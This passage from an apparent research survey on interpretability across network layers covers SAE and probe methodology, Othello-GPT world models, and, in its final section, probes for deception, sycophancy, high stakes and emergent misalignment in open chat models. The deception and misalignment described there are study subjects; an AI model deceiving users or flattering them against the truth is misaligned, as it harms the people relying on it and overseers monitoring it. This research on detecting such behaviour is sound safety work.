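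The method should be most useful in early and middle layers, where features act mainly through later features. A feature near the end of the network has few later features to connect to, so the words it promotes should be a better guide to its effect than they are for earlier features.

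## Depth trends that came from the measurement

The two ResNet studies disagreed about polysemanticity because they measured different things, and each may have found a real trend. Other depth trends come from a study's set-up and disappear when researchers change it. The clearest example is a result that its authors withdrew.

### A trend that disappeared

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running state. A gate controls how much each new step changes that state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer Mamba on about 21 years of daily data for 50 large US companies, mainly to predict each share's return over the next five days. They then used sparse autoencoders to study how each layer represents market regimes (rising, falling or sideways).

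The revised version of the study withdraws two findings reported in the first. One was that features became more specialised with depth, with 251 polysemantic features in layer 1, the second of the six layers, and 66 monosemantic features in layer 5, the last. The other was that a classifier using the layer 5 features identified the regime perfectly.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
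| Features in use, layer 1 | 312 | 67 |
| Features in use, layer 4 | 66 | 69 |
| Polysemantic features, layer 1 | 251 | 67 |
| Monosemantic features, layer 5 | 66 | 0 |
| F1 score for the regime, layer 5 | 1.00 | 0.398 |

Every layer now has 67 to 69 features in use, of which 64 to 68 count as polysemantic. The only monosemantic feature in the network is in layer 4.

Roy and colleagues blame data leakage, an extra training signal and the use of cut-offs. The leakage came from the regime labels, which a statistical model had created by sorting the days into three groups using four measurements, including market volatility and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. The Mamba received some of the same information as input, so it could largely work out the labels. The extra signal came from training a second output to name the regime. For the new version, the researchers removed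 this output and three of the overlapping inputs.

The F1 score reached 1.00 only with both the leaking inputs and the extra output. With either problem alone, it was about 0.37 to 0.40. After the corrections, the trained model scored 0.398, barely above an untrained Mamba (0.364) and below a simple classifier that used the raw inputs (0.435).

This comparison covered classification, so it doesn't show how much each problem contributed to the polysemanticity trend. But the extra output probably contributed. It came after the last layer, so training would have pushed that layer in particular to separate the regimes.

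### How a cut-off can create a trend

Roy and colleagues measured polysemanticity by how evenly a feature's activity was spread over the three regimes:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of time the feature is active in each regime, scaled to add up to 1. A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all three regimes and 0 if it is active in only one. The first version classified features scoring above 0.70 as polysemantic and those scoring below 0.30 as monosemantic, then counted the features in each category.

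Counting in this way can make a small difference look large. The table shows invented scores for five features at each of five layers.

| Layer | Scores | Average | Above 0.70 | Above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.69, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.69, 0.69, 0.72 | 0.69 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
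| 5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.68, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.68 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The average falls by only 0.04, but with a cut-off of 0.70, the share of polysemantic features falls from 100% to zero. With a cut-off of 0.65, the share shows no trend.

The cut-offs alone cannot explain the original depth trend in the Mamba study. In the corrected results, the average entropy is between 0.944 and 0.968 at every layer. Those results still sort features into polysemantic, mixed and monosemantic, and the counts are flat too, so the scores themselves must have changed.

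The corrected result also supports only a narrow conclusion. A feature that responds only to high trading volume, in any regime, would count as polysemantic here although it has a single clear role. The score also stays high for features that respond more strongly to one regime. A feature twice as active in falling markets as in either of the other regimes scores 0.95, about the same as the new averages, and one five times as active scores 0.72 and still counts as polysemantic. The model had also learned very little, since its predictions of returns on new data were slightly worse than always guessing the average. The study therefore removes the evidence for a trend in this model but provides little evidence about whether other networks have one.

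Roy and colleagues also withdrew a claim that individual layers specialized in tasks such as detecting crises or filtering noise. They had based it on how many of the gate's 512 channels differed significantly between regimes, which was at least 497. But with over 200,000 data windows, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. In the corrected model, the average gate value is between 0.717 and 0.732 for every regime at every layer.

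The original findings had passed several common checks, including tests on shuffled labels and on market crises held out of training. Testing on held-out crises could not reveal the leakage, because the labels and inputs overlapped in every period. Comparing the model with an untrained one was more informative, and researchers have done the same for language models.

### Explanation scores with random weights

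In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Weights | Token vectors at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random except embeddings | Random | Trained |
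| Fully random | Random | Random, but the same each time a token appears |
| Untrained | Pythia's starting weights | Pythia's starting values |
| Noise control | Trained | New random values each time a token appears |

For the two versions with newly randomised weights, the researchers gave each weight matrix the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream, at every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in the one-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer in the largest. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features per autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions with fuzzing, EleutherAI's test with marked tokens.

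The random and untrained models scored about as well as the trained ones, and all of them did much better than the noise control. In the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, scores fell with depth whether or not the model was trained. In the one-billion-parameter model, scores did not fall overall. In the largest model, the trained version seemed to score worse in later layers.

The reason may be that random layers scramble the activations but preserve much of their structure. Suppose an activation is the sum of two feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂. Multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

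Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂)

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁ and z₂ have not. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular token even after several random layers. In one fully random model, a feature at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". The noise control lacks such features because the same token never has the same vector twice. Real layers also include nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in small networks that these steps can make activations look even more like sparse sums of features, but they did not settle which of the two effects matters more.

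One measure, the spread of each feature's activity over different tokens in its strongest examples, did separate the trained models from the random ones. This spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random models, where most features responded to one token or a few. In random models, features with a wider spread also had worse descriptions, whereas the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model had some features that responded to many tokens and were still easy to describe.

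Given these results, neither a high explanation score nor a fall in scores with depth shows that a feature is part of something the model learned to compute, though both are commonly read that way. In the smaller models, the same fall occurs without any training. The decline in GPT-2 XL could have a similar cause, but this is a guess, because Heap and colleagues tested autoencoder features, not neurons.

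The control does not undermine the shift from word forms to meaning, because the increasing spread over tokens that supports it is absent from random networks. Nor does it undermine the evidence from steering and ablation, since those methods test how a feature affects a trained model's output. Heap and colleagues themselves say that autoencoders may well capture learned features that average explanation scores do not distinguish from simpler ones.

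### One word with several meanings

A separate problem affects measures of polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "bank loan" looks polysemantic, but it may only detect the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how often this happens in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two meanings from a collection of sentences in which people had labelled each word's meaning. They then compared the MLP activations for pairs of sentences. The table gives invented similarities for the four kinds of pair.

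| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Different word | 0.40 | 0.30 |

In this example, sharing a word raises similarity by 0.20 and sharing a meaning raises it by 0.10. Ait Hou and Hwa combine the two effects in a ratio:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

Here R = (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.30) ≈ 0.33. A value of 0 means word and meaning contribute equally, and 1 means only the word matters.

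| Position | GPT-2 | ELECTRA | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.735 | 0.686 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Near the middle | 0.423 | 0.250 | 0.422 | 0.476 |
| Last layer | 0.290 | 0.542 | 0.288 | 0.261 |

The ratio R was above zero at every layer of every model, so sharing a word mattered more than sharing a meaning throughout. If the two effects add up, as they roughly did in these models, the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R) / 2. In GPT-2, that share fell from about 87% at the first layer to 65% at the last. The fall was not always steady, and in ELECTRA, which reads text in both directions, the ratio rose again after the middle of the network.

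A study that measures polysemanticity by overlapping activations could therefore find a decline with depth only because the effect of word form gets weaker. But this does not explain the crowded early layers in Pythia, because the neuron that responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" was responding to phrases that share no words.

Sparse autoencoders don't remove the problem. Ait Hou and Hwa measured what share of the features active on an ambiguous word in GPT-2 responded about equally to both of its meanings. With a dictionary of 32,000 features, the share was 32% at layer 0, 18% at layer 8 and 29% at layer 11. A dictionary four times as large gave similar results. But responding equally to both meanings does not prove that a feature detects the word. One of their example features did so for 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, far too often for a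 detector of any particular word.

Word form is a substantial source of error in existing measures, but the size of its effect is also uncertain. For neurons that a standard score flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word form. This figure applies only to text chosen for its ambiguous words. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score in GPT-2, only about 10% of the flagged neurons changed category and the rest stayed polysemantic, though their correction was deliberately conservative.

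### Where meaning seems to be

The input text can also change which layer looks best. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) trained probes for 58 properties of words, such as how common, concrete or positive a word is. Most of these properties came from people's ratings or reaction times. They tested five encoders, which read a whole text at once, and five decoders, which predict the next token.

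The researchers obtained each word's activations in three ways: from the word by itself, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and from an average over 50 web sentences containing the word. For each layer, they measured how much of the variation in a property a linear probe could predict on new words, then subtracted the result of the same procedure with shuffled ratings.

When the probes were given words by themselves, their performance peaked more sharply in later layers. With either kind of context, they did better overall and the curve was much flatter, staying at 80–90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. On a curve this flat, a small random difference can move the best layer a long way, so its position means little. Changing the extraction method affected the results about as much as changing the model.

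Subtracting the control with shuffled ratings also changed which layers scored best. In encoders, the last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by raw accuracy, but only 7% after the subtraction. By the corrected measure, the final layer was not the best for any property in any model.

The order of the properties was more stable. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated an average position for each property, giving more weight to layers where the probe did better. Word frequency and similar properties came before emotional, sensory and social ones. With activations averaged over 50 sentences, the correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and it exceeded 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. This is good evidence that some kinds of information become accessible before others, but not that a property belongs to a particular layer. The 58 results are also not independent,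 because the properties overlap. Common words, for example, tend to be familiar and learned early.

### How well the autoencoder fits each layer

An autoencoder that fits some layers better than others can also produce a trend with depth. Heap and colleagues showed this in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Explanation scores did not decline overall with depth when they trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens. When they used only one million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations much less accurately, and the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers but fell sharply in later ones.

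Matching the reconstruction error across layers would help, but it would not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If one layer of a real model has a few common features and another has many rare ones, two autoencoders with the same reconstruction error could therefore miss very different shares of the layers' features.

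Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some of the autoencoders' parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One of the baselines is weaker evidence against normal autoencoders because it can still learn a lot. It lets each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point is 0.8, and a direction that has moved that far can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

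### Checks for a claim about depth

A claim that interpretability changes with depth is much stronger if it passes these checks:

- The researchers repeated the measurement on a network with random weights, at every layer. What matters is the difference between the trained and random curves, because a trend that appears in both does not need training to explain it.

- They report continuous scores, preferably with their spread at each layer. If they also count features above a cut-off, the trend should survive a different cut-off.

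- Their autoencoders have similar reconstruction error and sparsity at each layer, and they trained more than one per layer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Even repeated tests of one autoencoder can vary, as Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found for a standard set of quality measures.

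- They extracted the activations in more than one way, for example from words in different contexts. If the best layer moves but the order of the features stays the same, only the order is a finding about the model.

- They found the trend in more than one model, ideally from different families. The decline in neuron explanation scores in GPT-2 XL fails this check, because Llama 3.1 8B has a different curve. The shift from word forms to meaning passes it, and the results from random networks support it as well.

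## Othello-GPT: information that is present but not used

Researchers rarely know exactly what a language model should represent at a given point in a text, so they have little to check a probe or an autoencoder against. Board games avoid this problem because the rules determine the position after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learns only to predict legal moves in Othello. Later work found that the model's last layers contain an almost perfect copy of the board, but that changing this copy has no effect on the predicted moves.

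### The game and the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but not the current colour of the discs on them.

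Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers for each move. The four centre squares start full, so there are 60 possible moves, each with its own token. Li and colleagues trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when the team removed all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate was only 0.02%.

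### How a probe reads a square

For each square, a linear probe learns a direction for each of the three possible states and predicts the state whose direction gives the highest score.

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Their linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with an extra hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at layer 7 (counting from 1). On a network with random weights, the error rate of these same probes never fell below 25%, so their accuracy on the trained network depended on something it had learned in training.

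Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained on these labels were over 99% accurate in the later layers.

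The labels matter because a linear probe can add but not multiply. Let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when o × t = +1, and no weighted sum of o and t can calculate that product. In a recheck of these results, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports 74.5% accuracy for a linear probe with colour labels, which is lower than a baseline that accounts for where discs were placed but not for flips. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, accuracy was 98.6%. A low probe score can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

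### Edges first, then the centre

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own Othello-GPT and compared probes with sparse autoencoders at each layer. They trained autoencoders from ten random starting points and counted how often each square came up among the features that best identified a square's state. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and central squares also became prominent in layers 2 and 4.

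Du and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the fixed shape of the board to squares whose discs often flip. That is plausible, but the counts show only which squares have good features, not whether those features respond to changes.

The probes' accuracy rose with depth, but the MLP neurons that matched their directions showed no clear pattern across the Othello board. This differs from the autoencoder map partly because that map was made by counting features in the residual stream rather than individual neurons.

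Du and colleagues also looked for features that represent stable discs, which the opponent can never flip, and found most of them in layers 2 to 4. They acknowledge that these may instead be corner or edge features. One feature in layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 for the next three squares along the edge. A feature that only detected a disc in the corner could produce these scores, because the labelling rule counts an edge disc as stable only if a row of discs connects it to a corner. Du and colleagues' results also varied between the two autoencoder runs they compared.

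### Few board features in the autoencoders

Each of the 60 playable squares can be empty, mine or yours, which gives 180 possible board features. Probes can find all of them. An earlier experiment, which Du and colleagues cite, tested how many an autoencoder would find without labels. An autoencoder feature counted as a match if it identified a square's state with an AUROC above 0.9. At layer 6, the autoencoder matched only 9 of the 180, and all nine only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones. Using earlier layers and a less constrained autoencoder raised the number to 33, with the most matches in layers 2 to 4. The Othello model in this experiment was weaker than the original, and about 5% of its predictions were illegal moves.

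Probes could read the information from the same layer, so it was present even though the autoencoder lacked features for it. One autoencoder feature was active when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white. Training penalises the number of active features, so one feature for a common combination can incur a smaller penalty than five for separate squares.

*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies a six-layer model that plays on a 6 by 6 board. Simple rules about the game almost perfectly predicted 35.8% of the autoencoder features in the first layer but only 6.8% in the last. Many of the early rules were as basic as "nobody has played on this square yet". Probe accuracy instead rose from 79.0% in the first layer to 98.0% in the fifth, then dipped to 96.8% in the last.

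Although the percentage fell, the number of features that fitted a simple rule was highest in the last layer. It dropped from 221 in the first layer to 47 in the fifth, then rose to 280 in the last. The percentage was still lower there than in the first layer because Zhang analysed 4,108 features in the last layer and only 617 in the first.

### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by changing the activations until their probe read a slightly different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. Nanda and colleagues reached 0.10 with a simpler method, which adds the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream.

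Both teams edited several layers. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit at every later layer. Later layers can easily undo a single edit, because they also read the activations for earlier moves, which still describe the original board. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of models trained on variants of the game, still edits all eight layers at once and warns that this may be more than necessary. Editing every layer can show that the board affects the predictions, but not which layers use it.

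Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited a model's activations one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, ran the model on B, and changed the layer's activations to match the board after A. If the model uses the board at that layer, its predictions should become similar to those it makes after A. Over 50 games, the predictions shifted this way mostly when the edits were in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits at the last two layers had no effect.

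The table lists their probe accuracies, using the labels "mine" and "yours", alongside what each layer mainly does according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 90.8% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Main work | board | board | board | board | board | legal moves | legal moves | final output |

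Accuracy in reading the board rises up to layer 6 and then stays level, even in layers where editing the board representation no longer works.

The reason may be that an edit made after layer 7 comes too late to affect layers 6 and 7, which seem to compute the legal moves. Singh and colleagues found that small decision trees based on the board could describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 6 fairly well, and that removing such neurons did the most damage in layers 6 and 7. An edit made after layer 6 can still influence layer 7, and Hazineh and colleagues show an example of an edit at layer 6 that works as expected.

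This explanation combines results from separate studies, and some findings complicate it. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. The model may have shortcuts for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But the board representation still matters late in the game, since editing it at every layer cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

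In Zhang's smaller model, switching off nine features for one square in the fifth of six layers raised the probability of a newly legal move from 0.02% to 7.37%. The same change in the third or fourth layer had almost no effect. This result comes from a single position in one game, but it suggests that the layers where edits work are not always in the middle.

### Decodable and causally used

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, state the distinction formally. They split a network at some layer into two functions:

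output = f₂(Z), where Z = f₁(input)

Information is decodable at that layer if a simple function g, such as a linear probe, can calculate it from Z. It is causally used if changing it in Z changes the output in the way the new value implies. The first condition depends only on f₁, the layers up to that point, and the second also depends on f₂, the layers that follow. Suppose Z consists of Z₁ and Z₂, and the board is in Z₁. If f₂ depends only on Z₂, a probe can recover the board perfectly even though changing it in Z₁ would not change the output.

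A hypothetical four-layer network shows how information can be present but not used. A number b represents who owns one disc, and is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours" (the opponent's). A certain move is legal only if the disc is the opponent's.

- Layer 1 sets b to −0.3, a weak sign that the disc is the opponent's.
- Layer 2 adds −0.7, based on earlier moves, so b is now −1.0.
- Layer 3 reads b and stores "legal" in a separate part of the residual stream, because b is negative.
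- Layer 4 adds −0.2, which makes b easier to read. The output step uses only the stored result.

Now reverse the sign of b after one of the layers.

| Edit after layer | Probe accuracy | b before and after the edit | b when layer 3 reads it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | −0.3 → +0.3 | −0.4 | legal (no change) |
| 2 | 97% | −1.0 → +1.0 | +1.0 | illegal |
| 3 | 97% | −1.0 → +1.0 | −1.0 | legal (no change) |
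| 4 | 99% | −1.2 → +1.2 | −1.0 | legal (no change) |

The probe is most accurate after layer 4, but only an edit after layer 2 changes the prediction. An edit after layer 4 comes too late because the network has already used the information, while layer 2 outweighs an edit made after layer 1. When an edit has no effect, either explanation may apply, and a researcher can tell them apart by probing again at a later layer. If the network has restored the original value, the probe will show that value there.

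The same reasoning limits another finding by Hazineh and colleagues, from a one-layer model they trained. They could read most of the board from the model's activations, but editing those activations had no effect, so they concluded that the model does not use the board. However, only the output step follows the edited activations, so the layer could have used ownership information before the edit.

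### How far the results carry over

Othello-GPT shows that a trained transformer can keep information in readable form past the last layer where changing it affects the output. This is little evidence of where that layer would be in a large language model, because every Othello position requires the same calculation and the answer is a single token. A chat model writes long answers, and information that does not affect the next word may still affect a later one, because attention can retrieve it. A test of causal use in such a model therefore has to measure effects on the whole answer.

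Some direct evidence from larger models indicates that high probe accuracy does not guarantee causal influence. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports nearly perfect probes at every layer of two models that process images and text. In Chameleon-7B, the layers still differed in their causal role. In BAGEL, editing up to 16 directions at a layer where the probe worked did not produce the specific effect the researchers were looking for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes probes that predicted which animal Llama-3 8B would name in its next sentence, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. If the model used the information at the probed position, replacing the activations there with those from another prompt should have changed the animal. The results cast doubt on whether the model used that information.

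Large models also lack the known rules that make Othello-GPT easy to check. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), probes in the middle and late layers predicted almost perfectly whether an AI agent would ask a question or act. For the Qwen model, a classifier using only the prompt's content scored 0.93 to 0.99, so the probe could have been picking up similar cues. Without that comparison, the probe's accuracy would have looked like strong evidence of an internal decision.

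A readable board does not guarantee that an Othello model has learned the game properly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced a small fraction of that model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. In the version trained on random games, Cao and colleagues found that probes can also distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones. They have not yet tested whether changing the directions these probes use makes the model break the rules.

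## Safety probes in open chat models

Researchers can use the rules of Othello to determine what a correct board looks like. They have no such reference for deception or danger in chat models, so they collect examples with and without the property and train a probe to tell them apart. Anyone can do this at every layer of open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The best layer for a probe differs between properties, models and sets of examples, and it is often not the layer where changing the property has the most effect.

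### Three behaviours in one model

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) looked for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer chat model.

For deception, the researchers used 306 true facts, each shown once after an instruction to be an honest assistant and once after one to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and probed only the remaining words. In the sycophancy examples, a professor states a belief, and the reply either agrees with a false claim or gives the truth. In the high-stakes examples, a user describes either a situation with serious consequences, such as a dam that might fail, or a minor one, such as the design of a park.

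| | Deception | Sycophancy | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for detection | 12 | 19 | 20 |
| Relative depth | 37.5% | 59.4% | 62.5% |
| Cross-validated AUROC | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Best layers for steering | 11–15 | 6–10 | 6–10 |

Bajwa and Poesio chose the detection layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training examples. They split the examples into five groups and, at each layer, used four of them to calculate the difference between the average activations with and without the behaviour. They scored each example in the fifth group by how far its activation points in the direction of this difference, then calculated the AUROC of these scores. They repeated this with each group as the fifth, averaged the five AUROCs for each layer, and picked the layer with the highest average, or the earliest one in a tie. The table shows invented results for three layers.

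| Layer | AUROC on each group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90, 0.86, 0.91, 0.88, 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.96, 0.92, 0.97, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.95 |

The rule selects layer 12, and someone who reads only the selected layer will not know that layer 20 did equally well.

Both versions of a fact have to go into the same group when the data is split. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) tested probes on pairs of examples that were nearly identical but had opposite labels. When a random split put one half of a pair in the training data and the other half in the test data, a probe at layer 8 was right only 24% of the time, far worse than guessing, because each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping pairs together raised the accuracy to 56%. Choosing a layer based on the random-split scores would have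 been meaningless.

### Why high stakes might take longer to read

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a property becomes readable at later layers if the model has to assemble it from more information. The deception probe covered a median of six tokens, and the two versions differed by a single instruction. The high-stakes probe covered a median of 58 tokens, and the stakes depend on the whole situation. The replies in the sycophancy data are short, but the probe has to relate each reply to the truth of the user's claim, since 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had reported a similar pattern, in which true and false statements separated at later layers when the statements were more complex.

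The difference between the layers is smaller than it looks, though the explanation is plausible. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so layer 20 would have worked almost as well as layer 12. Deception became readable earlier than high stakes and stayed readable. Each behaviour had only one training set, so complexity varied together with text length and the way the researchers built the examples. A set of deception examples with different lengths and levels of complexity would separate these factors.

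Earlier probes on larger models found deception and high stakes at shallower relative depths than in the 8-billion-parameter model. In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research built a probe for strategic deception at layer 22 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B, or 27.5% depth. In the same year, McKenzie and colleagues read high stakes at layer 31 of another 80-layer model, or about 39% depth. The deception probe was shallower than the high-stakes probe, as in the 8-billion-parameter model.

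The high-stakes comparison is especially useful because Bajwa and Poesio took their training examples from McKenzie and colleagues' dataset. The best layer still moved from 39% to 62.5% of network depth, so text complexity alone cannot determine it. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may understand the stakes sooner. The teams also chose the best layer differently, with McKenzie and colleagues comparing the accuracy of trained classifiers and Bajwa and Poesio comparing the AUROC of a difference in averages.

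Other evidence on model size is mixed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best layer was deeper in larger models. Its own probes, which predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a wrong answer, worked best at layer 23 in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, about 64% of the way through. The AUROCs at that layer were 0.726 and 0.712, but the margins of error overlapped with those of most neighbouring layers, so performance was roughly flat across a broad range of layers in both models.

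### Reading late and steering early

Bajwa and Poesio selected the steering layers with a different test. They showed the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They then added the direction at one layer and measured how far the answer moved towards "yes":

effect = (steered − original) / (real − original)

Each term is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and "real" is the value for transcripts that contain the behaviour. If the original value is −0.6, the real value is 0.4 and the steered value is −0.1, steering has covered half the distance from the original value to the real one, so the effect is 0.5. The researchers chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

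For high stakes, the steering block was layers 6 to 10, at 19–31% depth, and the best detection layer came ten layers later. Sycophancy had a similar gap. The detection layer fell inside the steering block only for deception.

One possible reason is that later layers can build on a change made at layer 6. By layer 20, the model may already have used its estimate of the stakes, so the estimate would still be readable but have little further effect, like the board in Othello-GPT's last layers. Bajwa and Poesio did not test this directly.

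Their steering test also covers only one kind of effect. On real conversations unlike the training examples, steering at double strength moved the model's yes-or-no answer by 1.34 times the full distance. But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge's rating of how seriously the replies treated the situation rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 10. Layers 6 to 10 therefore work best for changing the model's verdict on a transcript, but a test based on its replies might have selected other layers.

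The direction matters as well as the layer. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared six ways of building a direction for a known concept, across 15 tasks and ten language models. Directions based on the activations themselves were best for detection, while those based on gradients, which measure how a small change would affect the model's prediction error, were best for steering. An auditor who finds a good monitoring direction at layer 20 may therefore need a different direction and a different layer to change the behaviour.

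### Harmful text and harmful models

Commercial and open "guard models" label prompts and replies as safe or harmful. They are usually language models with extra training, and they decide at the last layer. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier layers of an ordinary model contain better information. They trained a separate linear probe at every layer of Qwen3-4B and averaged the F1 scores over seven benchmarks. The middle layers scored highest, at about 79. A guard model built from the same model scored 83.4.

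Jiao and colleagues attribute the decline in probe scores near the last layers to the model's shift from representing meaning to predicting the next word. That fits the general account of a transformer's layers, although probe scores alone are not enough to confirm it. *GAVEL* (2026), a system that detects misuse from activations, found a similar range in Mistral-7B. Of the four blocks of neighbouring layers tested, layers 13–26 (41–81% of the way through the network) worked best, but a block that wide doesn't locate the information very precisely.

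A model's own harmful behaviour may differ from harmful text in a prompt. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied versions of Qwen 2.5 32B fine-tuned on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model harmful on unrelated topics, which is known as emergent misalignment. A judge model rated the replies, and the researchers trained probes at every eighth layer to separate harmful replies from harmless ones.

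The AUROCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 and peaked around layers 32 to 48 of 64, or 50–75% depth. Probes trained on one of the six models also worked on the others, and worked best at the same layers. This could help auditors, who rarely have labelled examples from the model they are investigating. But all six models came from the same original model, so this is only weak evidence that probes transfer between model families.

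The team also trained probes to predict whether a model would describe itself as aligned or misaligned. The probes scored above 0.9 from layer 8 onwards and varied little across later layers. They may have worked this early because the researchers averaged activations over the model's answer. Many answers were a label or a number, so the words alone could reveal the result at an early layer.

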